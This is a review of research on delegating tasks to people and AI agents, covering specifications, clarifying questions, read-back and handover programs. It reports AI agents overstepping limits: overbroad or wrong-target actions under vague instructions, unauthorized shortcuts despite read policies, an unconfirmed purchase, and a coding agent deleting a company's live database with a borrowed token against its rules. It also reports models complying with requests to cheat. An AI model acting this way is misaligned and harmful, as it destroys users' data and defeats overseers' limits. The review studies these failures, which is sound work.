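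The company commanders' reasoning is more informative than the percentage. Those who matched referred to the statement of intent and the need to coordinate with neighboring units, while those who didn't generally left out the intent. Some kept to their assigned mission even though a nearby event threatened the battalion's goal. Another planned a maneuver that the company didn't have time to complete.

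Shattuck and Woods cite earlier research on nuclear power plants that found the same two errors. Operators either followed a procedure by rote after circumstances had changed, or improvised without enough knowledge to do it well. Delegators risk the first error when they rely on detailed rules and the second when they rely on a stated purpose.

### What people write for a colleague and for an AI

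Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, examined which approach people choose when they delegate to AI. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all with extensive experience of AI tools. Each participant imagined managing a team and chose a project that would take a new member a few months, such as designing a gesture-controlled musical instrument or planning a major home renovation. Participants then spent 20 minutes writing a specification for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, in varying order, and were interviewed afterwards.

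The researchers described the AI as competent, built on the latest models, and able to search the internet, write documents, and write and run code. Even so, specifications for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175-word average for the human colleague.

Both kinds of document covered motivation, goals, success criteria and milestones. When writing for a colleague, participants focused on the goal and left open how to reach it, which Petridis and colleagues compare to handing over a compass. Participants suggested possible directions, explained why the project was exciting, and asked questions such as "would you be interested in...?"

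Participants gave the AI constraints, or "railway tracks." All 16 prescribed the form of the output, and one of them required a novelty score between 0 and 100. Half listed the sources the AI should use, and many set conditions under which it had to stop and report. One participant told the AI to explore freely, which nobody thought they needed to tell a colleague.

In the interviews, participants explained these differences through four beliefs.

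| | Belief about an AI | Belief about a colleague | Effect on the AI's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Follows the letter of an instruction and misses its spirit | Works out what the project really needs | Detailed steps and evaluation criteria |
| Drive | Presses ahead until it has produced something | Needs motivation and a sense of ownership | Required pauses and reports |
| Knowledge | Knows a vast amount but may apply it wrongly | Has relevant expertise and shares common ground | Approved sources and methods |
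| Capacity | Can read almost anything at little cost | Has limited time and attention | Large amounts of background material |

One participant worried that an AI told only to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that the team would struggle to maintain. A colleague would realize that the project needed something simple. The participant with the renovation project left the list of planning offices out of the colleague's version, because anyone worth hiring for the job would know where to go.

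Nobody ran the specifications, so the study shows only what 16 experienced users believe agents need, and those beliefs could be out of date or wrong. A shorter, more open document might have worked just as well with an AI, and some of the colleagues might have preferred the longer one. The belief that AI labor costs almost nothing probably also reflects the participants' employer, a large technology company where staff rarely see what it costs.

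A direct test would be to give both versions of each specification to the same agent, and ideally to a person too, and compare the results. This would be easy to set up because the participants already wrote both versions.

### What agents do when the instruction is vague

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* offers evidence about how agents behave rather than how users think they behave. The researchers created 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an outdated branch (a separate line of work on a program's code) or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction but kept the system and the correct action the same. The versions ranged from naming a single branch to referring to something like "the old one" when several branches fitted.

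The agents ran without a person approving each step. They used three harnesses and fairly small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent changed the right object and did nothing broader or more destructive than necessary.

The agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the model and harness. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 56% to 68%. These averages are a poor guide to ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague. The comparison between clear and vague instructions is more useful. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and the same action could both affect the wrong target and be too broad.

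| What changed in the instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: named exactly → vaguest | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intended action: clear → vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Setting: contained → shared or live | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

An agent could often recover from a vague description of the action if the target was clear, but it usually chose wrongly when the target was vague. Naming the exact file or branch therefore seems to be one of the easiest improvements a delegator can make, but nearly a third of actions were too broad even when the instruction named the target.

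The setting made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the work in a contained setting and in 64.0% when a mistake would have spread to other people and been impossible to undo. A competent colleague would usually slow down in the second setting without being told to.

The harm also depended on what the agent could change. Actions were too broad in 14% of runs on tasks such as closing an issue in a project tracker, but in 60% to 77% of runs on tasks involving shared controls for traffic, capacity or alerts. In the sales office, a careless edit to a draft affects one report, but one to the master list of regions affects every report that uses it.

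Participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues believed that agents press ahead and that they are literal. These results support the first belief better than the second. The agents often did press ahead, but "literal" is a poor description of an agent that picks a branch when told about "the old one", because nothing in the instruction identifies that branch. The models also differed widely, with DeepSeek-v4 acting in 83% of runs and Haiku in about 48%.

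### Whether a reason extends a rule

A delegator who can't list every forbidden action could instead explain why each rule exists, hoping the agent will apply the reasons to new cases. Anthropic's guide to prompting recommends this, though it reports no measurements. In its example, the user explains that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud, so the answer should contain no ellipses. A model given this reason might also avoid other symbols that are hard to pronounce.

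A fair test would give some agents only a rule and others the same rule with its reason, then put both groups in a situation that the rule doesn't cover but the reason does. Three related studies tested something different.

*The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents impossible tasks. When the instructions didn't say what to do about flawed tests, the model Fable usually referred the problem to a human and then stopped. When told to stop if the tests were logically flawed, it tended to stop without referring the problem to anyone first. The explicit rule replaced a response that many delegators would have preferred. Other models responded differently.

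*Instrumental Choices* (2026) examined 83 cases in which agents took unauthorized shortcuts to finish a task. In 69 of them, the agent had already opened the policy or another document that set out the limit, so having the limit in the context window is sometimes not enough. Because the review covered only violations, it doesn't show how often agents that read a policy go on to break it. In a small follow-up, a reminder of the policy and a limit placed directly in the prompt each reduced the shortcuts to 4 out of 18.

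Explanations can also mislead. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes programming tasks in which users report a fault and add their own theory of its cause. Agents often follow the theory even when it is wrong. A manager usually knows best why a rule exists but may be wrong about why the October total looks low, so it is safer to label that kind of explanation as a guess.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

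On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted more than 30 hours and that the company later got its data back.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in "staging", a test copy of the system, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. The volume, hosted by a company called Railway, held the live data. To delete it, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token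 for managing web addresses, without realizing that it also allowed deletions.

Crane argues that the agent ignored its limits. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's settings, and when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reproduces two of them. The first, which included an expletive, was never to guess, and the second prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them.

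The second rule did not literally apply, because the agent deleted the volume through Railway rather than Git, a program that tracks versions of code. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* treats the incident as underspecification, in which the user meant the work to stay in staging but the instruction did not enforce that limit.

A missing fact may also have contributed. The agent wrote in its explanation that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that the volume had the same name in both environments. If the agent believed it was deleting test data, a rule against deleting any volume without permission would have been more likely to stop it than a rule against deleting live data.

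The explanation is weak evidence, however. Gizmodo points out that a chatbot can't truly confess or be expected to assign blame accurately. Abdelwahab provides firmer evidence in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side and confirms the command, the token and the fact that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

PocketOS had probably stated one relevant limit, the rule against guessing, but left a more specific one unstated. Nobody has reported rerunning the task with the specific limit added, so it is uncertain whether this was a specification failure. Most competent colleagues would have hesitated to use a password from an unrelated file to delete something, even without either rule.

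The rule about git also suggests that giving an agent reasons may not be enough. The rule nearly stated its own reason by naming "destructive/irreversible" commands, and a person would probably have extended it to storage volumes. The agent made that connection only after Crane asked, when it described the deletion as "far worse than a force push", one of the git commands the rule mentioned. The model could apparently apply the reason to a new case, but it failed to do so while it was trying to fix the credentials.

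Crane concludes that written rules are only advice and that the systems an agent uses have to enforce the important limits. Railway partly agrees. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens were available but accepts that the process for creating one didn't make the choice clear. Crane disputes that narrower tokens were available. Railway has since made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours, and its documentation describes a file-deletion command that now won't run for an AI agent. Protections like these work even if the agent has misunderstood both the rule and its purpose.

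### Rules, purposes and limits

A worker given explicit rules doesn't have to infer anything, and agents in the AM-Bench experiment nearly always obeyed the rules they received. But no list of rules is complete, and following one can be wrong. In a field study that Shattuck and Woods cite, technicians worked with a computer system that gave instructions for solving problems. In 78% of cases, the correct solution departed from the planned procedure.

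A stated purpose helps with cases that nobody foresaw. If the sales manager explains that the directors will use the report to decide where to hire, the worker can see that a missing region matters more than an untidy layout. But the worker can't infer a task's limits from its purpose. Nothing about hiring implies that customer records are private, and a worker eager to help the directors might even add a list of major customers. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the volume to get its task working again.

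Delegators therefore need to state limits separately, preferably with their own reasons. A worker told only "Don't attach the customer list" could still name a large customer in the commentary. The reason, "Our contracts promise to keep customers' purchases private", rules out both, if the worker makes the connection. The evidence from PocketOS suggests that a delegator should give the rule as well as the reason.

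For the sales report, the manager might write:

> The directors will use this report to decide where to hire, so accurate regional totals matter more than finishing today. Use only the file "October sales – accounts". Do not name customers in the report or send their records outside the company, because our contracts require us to keep their purchases private. Do not change or delete anything outside the report folder.

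This brief takes less than a minute to read. It ranks two priorities, names the file, explains the privacy rule, and sets a boundary that doesn't require the manager to predict every mistake. None of these studies compared a brief this short with a long list of rules. The manager can also copy the sales file without the customers' names and give the agent only that copy, so the records' privacy no longer depends on how the agent interprets the brief.

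## Clarifying questions, read-back and check-ins

The worker is often the first to find a gap in a brief. The worker opens the folder and finds two sales files to choose between, and the manager knows how to choose. A short exchange can fill the gap before it does any damage.

The exchange happens only if someone starts it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague research requests by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing a problem. A junior could respond to the two files in any of these ways.

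### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if the mistake it prevents would cost more, on average, than the interruption:

expected saving = *p* × *R* − *I*

Here *p* is the chance of guessing wrong, *R* is the cost of redoing the work, and *I* is the cost of interrupting the manager. Suppose the worker has no idea which of two files is right, so *p* is 50%. If redoing the report costs $60 of people's time and an interruption costs $10, guessing costs $30 on average, $20 more than asking. A question about the font isn't worth asking, because even if the worker has a 50% chance of choosing one the manager dislikes, changing it might cost $4, so guessing costs only $2 on average.

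This assumes that the manager catches every mistake. Suppose instead that one wrong report in ten goes unnoticed and leads the directors to hire in the wrong region, at a cost of $3,000. A wrong guess then costs $354 on average (0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $3,000).

| What the worker does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Picks a file without mentioning it | $177 (0.5 × $354) |
| Picks a file and says so at the top of the report | $30 (0.5 × $60) |
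| Asks first | $10 |

The second row assumes the manager reads the note and corrects any mistake. Stating the assumption avoids most of the expected loss without holding up the work, so it is a good choice when the manager is hard to reach. A question is worth asking, compared with a silent guess, if the chance of guessing wrong is above about 3%. If the manager caught every mistake, the threshold would be about 17%.

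An answer can also make a further question useful, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out. Once the worker knows to use the accounts department's file, they may notice that it lists cancelled orders and ask whether to subtract them.

The worker can sometimes find the answer without asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search old records, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an old email names the right file, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the email if it exists. The first search succeeds 30% of the time. Each failure makes it less likely that the email exists, so the chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, and at some point asking is better than searching again.

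In this model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the manager can reply while the agent lays out the report. The best time to ask also changes if one person supervises several agents, since each question may delay the answer to another. In simulations of 864 cases, a method that took these delays into account cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. Wang, Liu and Wang assume that every answer is correct.

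### Why juniors hesitate to ask

A junior may also see a personal risk in asking that the manager doesn't see. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on medical trainees, finds that they worry about losing trust, autonomy or reputation, and about comparing badly with their peers. A junior who fears looking foolish may guess which file to use even though asking would be better for the company.

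According to the review, trainees ask more readily when supervisors are approachable and available and make clear when to call. They ask less when a supervisor is intolerant, mentions being busy, or complains about earlier calls. This discouragement may matter only when it isn't obvious whether a problem justifies a call, but that is true of many gaps in a specification.

The fear isn't universal. *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training* surveyed trainee doctors about calling a supervisor during an appointment. Only 19% thought calling lowered the patient's opinion of their competence, while 57% thought it made no difference and 25% thought it improved the patient's opinion. Trainees who had spent less than six months at their practice had almost four times the odds of expecting a worse opinion, although the estimate is imprecise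 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 11). If the same is true in offices, new employees may be the most reluctant to ask, even though they most need to.

Questions also help people learn. Sturman, Jorm and Parker (2020), in *With a grain of salt?*, describe trainees' requests for help as important for both their professional development and patient safety. A manager might therefore welcome some questions from a junior even if answering them takes more time than it saves this month. An answer given to an agent helps next month only if someone adds it to a context file or the agent's notes.

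### Read-back in hospitals

A worker who has misunderstood the instructions may not realize there is anything to ask. Read-back deals with this by having the worker restate the plan so the delegator can correct it.

Hospitals use read-back when one doctor hands patients over to another at the end of a shift. I-PASS, a standard structure for these handovers, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, which is the read-back.

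Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced I-PASS in children's units at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year. Nurses looked for possible errors in 10,740 admissions. Two doctors classified each incident without knowing whether it had happened before or after the change.

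Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 incidents per 100 admissions. Harm that the doctors judged unpreventable hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to read-back, because the program also included the other four parts of I-PASS, as well as a two-hour workshop, role-playing, a computer course, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which elements mattered most. Read-back became more common at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

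A later randomized trial of a Spanish version of the program, in six children's intensive care units in Argentina, did not find the same benefit (Jorro-Barón and colleagues, 2021, *BMJ Quality & Safety*). Staff followed the handover structure much more closely, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 incidents per 1,000 patient-days both with and without the program. The results are consistent with anything from a 26% decrease to a 34% increase in harm, so the program may have helped somewhat, but probably not as much as in the North American study.

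Staff may also believe that a handover program has worked even when measured outcomes don't change. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 60% of the 54 staff who answered a survey thought the program had reduced errors and near misses. Rates of readmission, infection and several other complications did not change significantly, though these depend on much more than handovers.

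Read-back can also miss a gap. If the manager says "prepare the monthly sales report" and the junior replies "I'll prepare the monthly sales report", neither has said which file to use. The manager learns more if the junior says how they intend to do it: "I'll add up the orders in the file called 'October sales – final' and subtract cancellations."

### How much questions help AI agents

LHAW, the experiment by Pu and colleagues that removed details from long tasks, also tested what happened when agents could ask for those details. The researchers first had a language model find the removable details in each task. It scored each detail's "criticality", meaning how badly a wrong value would affect the result, and its "guessability", meaning how easily an agent could work out the right value. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, and the two gave a priority for removal:

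priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Like *p* × *R* in the sales calculation, this combines the chance of a wrong guess with the damage it would do. If a critical detail is a file name that the agent could find by listing the folder, its guessability and priority are both 0.5. If only the user knows the name, its priority is 1.

The researchers created 285 shortened versions this way. They also tried replacing details with vague phrases such as "the file", which hurt performance more than deleting them. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19.2% of the vague versions and 29.6% of those with deletions. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages an agent to make confident assumptions, while an agent may notice that a deleted detail is missing.

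The table shows the average share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts.

| Type of task | Full request | Shortened request | Shortened request, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Clarifying questions recovered a little over half of the success lost on the tool tasks, but only about a fifth on the office tasks and a third on the software tasks. The last two estimates are rougher because several shortened versions came from the same original task.

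Most of the benefit came from tasks that agents could rarely complete without the missing detail. On such tasks in MCP-Atlas, asking questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%. On tasks where results had varied, its success rate rose only from 73% to 77%.

### Asking too much and too little

Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. Each cell shows the share of attempts in which the model asked at least one, followed by the change in success when it could ask.

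| Model | Tool tasks | Office tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32 points | 87%, +6.5 points | 81%, +22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 points | 79%, +5.9 points | 11%, no change |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 points | 32%, +4.2 points | 0%, −1 point |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 gained no more than Sonnet 4.5 despite asking more than twice as many questions in total. On the software tasks, however, asking readily gave it a clear advantage. Whether a model asks too much also depends on how disruptive each interruption is, which the experiment didn't measure.

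A single sentence about the user's availability can change how often an agent asks questions. Across 300 attempts at the tool tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when the prompt described the user as very busy and told it to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 186 with the original prompt, and 266 when the prompt described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help. The increase from 124 to 186 questions raised average progress through the tasks by 6.6 percentage points, but the further increase to 266 added only 2.3.

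A supervisor who makes clear when to call has a similar effect, though an agent presumably isn't protecting its reputation. The sales manager could write, "Ask me if you find two sources for the same figure. Choose the layout yourself."

Training can also improve this judgment. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to decide when to ask questions asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It chose correctly between asking and proceeding for about 84% of all instructions, vague and clear combined.

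### Which missing details matter most

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which details an agent should ask for. They rewrote descriptions of software faults to leave out up to three of six kinds of information, such as the error message, the expected behavior or the steps that trigger the fault. An agent succeeded 23.7% of the time on 700 of these descriptions, compared with 43.8% on the full versions.

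To divide the loss among the six kinds, the researchers used Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they share out a team's earnings according to what each member contributes. The difficulty is that one detail may be worth more when another is present. Suppose a sales agent succeeds this often:

| Information given | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither detail | 20% |
| File name only | 50% |
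| Definition of "sales" only | 30% |
| Both | 90% |

If the manager supplies the file name first, it adds 30 points and the definition then adds 40. If the definition comes first, it adds 10 points and the file name then adds 60. The Shapley value is each item's average over both orders, so the file name accounts for 45 points of the 70-point gain and the definition for 25.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information present, and calculated Shapley values for its predictions. They didn't test every combination of information for every fault. Error information had the largest average effect (0.183), followed by details about how to implement the fix (0.098). Expected behavior had a smaller effect (0.057).

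The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only suggestive. The researchers also averaged the sizes of the effects regardless of direction, so the values alone don't show whether a detail helped. They argue that people often omit less important details, but they give inconsistent figures for how often people leave out error information (65% in one place and 33% in another). If 65% is right, error information is the kind people leave out most often, even though it seems to matter most.

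A useful question must also be one the user can answer. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the shortened description lacked the answer and the full one contained it. By this measure, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. A user can usually say which version of a program they have, but probably not which version is "optimal". Likewise, a sales manager can more easily say which file last month's report used than which definition of sales is best.

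They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask relevant, answerable questions. On 250 faults, the agent succeeded 22.4% of the time without questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's and 41.6% when given the full description. CLARITI averaged 3.0 questions, while GPT-5 averaged 5.1. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions from CLARITI's training, success fell to 24.4%, little better than without questions.

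### Agents that act without knowing the task

An agent may fail to ask a question even when it has no task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the record of earlier steps, and told the agents they could either act or ask a question. They tested five models on 400 such situations, ten times each.

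GPT-5.6 Sol took an action in 81.3% of its responses in the household setting, 36.7% in the science setting and 94.6% in the shopping setting. It acted most often when the earlier steps suggested what to do next. In the household setting, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

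Some models detected the problem and carried on anyway. In one shopping task, Qwen3.5-Plus detected that nobody had stated the user's goal. It then inferred that the user probably wanted gray curtains because it had already selected them, and it bought them. An agent could make the same mistake with the sales report by treating its earlier choice of file as evidence that the file is correct.

The percentages probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary work. A person holding a phone beside a safe might open the safe too, and that would do little harm. Real delegators also rarely replace a whole request with "xxxx". Buying the curtains is more worrying, because it commits the user to a choice nobody confirmed.

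Liu and colleagues suggest that training may explain this. A model that learns from recordings of completed tasks can often predict the next action from the previous ones without using the task description. When they trained seven open models on such recordings, the models' internal attention to the task description generally declined.

Their results also show a limit of read-back. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to restate the task before acting, then changed the task partway through. In one case, the model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. The model was restating the task to itself, so nobody could correct it, but a correct restatement to a manager wouldn't guarantee the right action either.

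### When the answer arrives

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly the answer to a clarifying question loses its value. The researchers supplied the missing information at different points in 84 shortened tasks from LHAW, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The percentages in the first column below show when they supplied it, as a share of the steps the agent usually needed with the full request. The other columns show how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts.

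| Information arrived | Goal, tool tasks | Inputs, tool tasks | Goal, software tasks | Inputs, software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, knowing the goal helped a lot after 10% of the work but very little after half of it. On the software tasks, late information still helped, perhaps because an agent can revise code it has already written. The researchers' summary is that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the software results contradict this. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

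Agents left to decide when to ask clarifying questions asked late, if at all. In 300 sessions of office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Timing made little difference to success on these tasks, but agents rarely completed them even when given the full request.

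### What simulated users leave out

In LHAW and *Asking What Matters*, a language model simulated the user. It had the full task description and replied at once. A real sales manager might tire of questions, take three hours to reply, or answer from memory and name last year's file. They might not know which file is right, or might not have decided what the report should show. These experiments therefore probably overestimate how much clarifying questions help in an office.

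In other ways, they may underestimate it. The simulated user in LHAW answered only questions about the deleted details, and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgment. A real manager who was asked about the two files might say, "Use the one from accounts, and leave out the customer names." The question might also prompt the manager to delete the duplicate file, which would help every later worker.

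### Questions, plans and check-ins compared

The sales manager could invite questions before the work starts, ask for a plan, or require a check-in at a set point, which many users say they want from agents.

| Method | What starts the exchange | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before the work starts | The worker notices a gap | Gaps the worker doesn't notice, or that appear only during the work |
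| A restated plan | The manager requires it every time | Choices the plan doesn't mention, and actions that depart from it |
| A check-in at a set point | The worker reaches that point | Harm already done by then |

Clarifying questions cost the manager money only when the worker asks them, but the worker has to notice the gap first. Suppose the agent notices that there are two files only 30% of the time, and otherwise picks one without saying so. With the earlier figures, relying on questions costs an average of $127 (0.3 × $10 + 0.7 × $177). Reading a plan costs $10 every time, but if the plan names the file, the manager can correct the choice even if the agent never noticed the other file. Plan review loses this advantage once the manager deletes the duplicate or records the right file in a context file.

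Telling an agent to plan first may also make it ask more questions. In LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 80% of its attempts at office tasks when told to plan first, and in 73% with the standard prompt. It didn't complete more tasks overall, so the extra questions may not have been very useful.

A check-in can reveal problems that nobody could have seen at the start, such as a regional total that is half of last month's. The manager should schedule the first one before the agent has done much that would need redoing. An agent often has to open the folder before it can say anything useful, so a good point for the sales report is after it has looked at the files but before it calculates anything:

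> Look through the folder first, but don't change anything. Then tell me which file you will use, how you will calculate sales, and anything you are unsure about. Wait for my reply before you calculate the totals.

This instruction combines a plan, an invitation to ask questions and an early check-in. None of these researchers tested such an instruction or compared the three methods on the same tasks. It could catch the wrong file, but it might not protect the customer records, because an agent that hasn't yet thought of using an outside website to make a chart won't mention one in its plan. The manager still has to state the privacy rule.

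## Experiments that give people and AI systems the same manager or the same instructions

Almost every comparison so far has been between separate experiments, one on people and one on AI systems. The doctors who read back their handovers and the agents that asked about deleted details did different work for different delegators, so any difference in their results could have causes other than whether the worker was a person or an AI system. Some researchers have partly solved this problem by giving people and AI systems the same manager or the same instructions.

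### The same leaders with human and AI teams

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), the same 249 people each led six teams of human followers and six teams of AI followers. GPT-4o generated the AI followers' replies from a prompt much like the instructions the human followers read.

The teams solved puzzles by text chat. In one, they had to identify a rare fish and the virus it had, each from five options. The leader and three followers each received eight clues, half of them private. Some clues ruled out an option, and others were true but useless. Followers could write only to the leader, who questioned them and then divided 100 points among the options. If the clues left two fish equally likely, the best answer gave each 50 points.

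The researchers assigned leaders to human teams at random, so a leader whose teams kept doing well was probably part of the reason. But a leader can also carry a team by typing fast or being good at puzzles. Weidmann and colleagues therefore tested these skills and fluid intelligence beforehand, and calculated a second score that leaves them out:

leadership score = average of (team's score − score predicted from the leader's own skills)

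Leaders made a large difference. Those one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below.

Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI followers. The correlation between their two average scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for noise in each test (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88). For the leadership scores, the corrected correlation was 0.69. Some people therefore seem to have a skill, beyond being clever or quick, that helps them lead both people and AI.

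### What the correlation leaves open

The correlation doesn't show that whatever works with people will work with AI, because it only compares leaders with one another. Suppose three managers each get the same results from people as from AI, and then all three start giving worked examples. If the examples add 10 points to each manager's score with people and take 10 points off each manager's score with AI, the correlation stays the same.

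| Manager | People, before → after | AI, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 50 | 40 → 30 |
| B | 60 → 70 | 60 → 50 |
| C | 80 → 90 | 80 → 70 |

The correlation is a perfect 1 both before and after, although the practice helped one group and harmed the other.

Weidmann and colleagues looked at what successful leaders said. For each behavior, the table shows how many standard deviations higher a leader's score was when the behavior was one standard deviation more common.

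| Behavior | With people | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing more words | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Asking more questions | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Taking more turns in the conversation | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Saying "we" and "us" | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Expressing positive emotion | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The columns are similar except in the last row, where the difference is small enough to be chance, though friendliness would plausibly matter less to GPT-4o. The experiment also didn't assign some leaders to ask more questions and others to ask fewer. Good leaders may ask more because they notice what is missing. If so, a rule to ask more questions wouldn't help a leader who doesn't notice. The number of questions accounted for only about 2% of the variation in leaders' scores, and all five behaviors together accounted for 14% with people and 8% with AI.

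The puzzles also differ from delegation because the followers held facts and the leader did the work, as if the sales manager had to write the report by interviewing the staff. The leader never handed over a task that a follower could misunderstand. Some leaders said strong human followers were better to work with because they filtered out useless clues and occasionally suggested a strategy.

### The same instructions for people and language models

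In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) kept the instructions the same. They asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting ten die rolls, once for a human worker and once for a chatbot. The writer earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report paid 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

Another 975 people then carried out the instructions, as did GPT-4. The human workers earned a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted. Both kinds of worker received some instructions meant for people and some meant for machines, without being told which was which.

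In a second version of the experiment, the writers earned money by sorting numbers, had to declare their earnings, and paid a 35% tax on the amount they declared, which went to the Red Cross. The figures below are for requests to cheat as much as possible and come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

| Task | People who complied | GPT-4 complied |
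|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Taxes | 26% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 both complied with honest instructions more than 96% of the time. Testing only honest instructions would have suggested that they respond to instructions in the same way.

Swapping the instructions between people and GPT-4 matters because people might phrase a dishonest request more bluntly for a machine. In the die-roll experiment, GPT-4 still complied with requests meant for people, and many people still refused requests meant for machines, so the difference in compliance came from the workers, not the wording.

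GPT-4 did what the writer asked, so this isn't a specification failure. But if a sales manager tells a junior to count cancelled orders as sales, the junior may refuse, which gives the company another protection against a bad brief. The models in this experiment provided less of this protection, though they date from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones may refuse more often.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding reminders to the requests for maximum cheating, using GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, any of the reminders made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models still usually cheated after a general statement that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. They usually stopped only when the request ended with "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." In the tax task, milder reminders at the end of the request also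 worked for most models. A delegator who wants a limit to hold should probably name the forbidden action and put the rule next to the task, at least with models like these.

### Vague goals that suit the delegator

In two earlier experiments, with 597 and 801 people, Köbis and colleagues varied the form of the instructions to the worker, which was a simple program instead of a language model. Some delegators wrote a rule for each number on the die. Others chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from, and still others turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit."

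| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose past reports as training data | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

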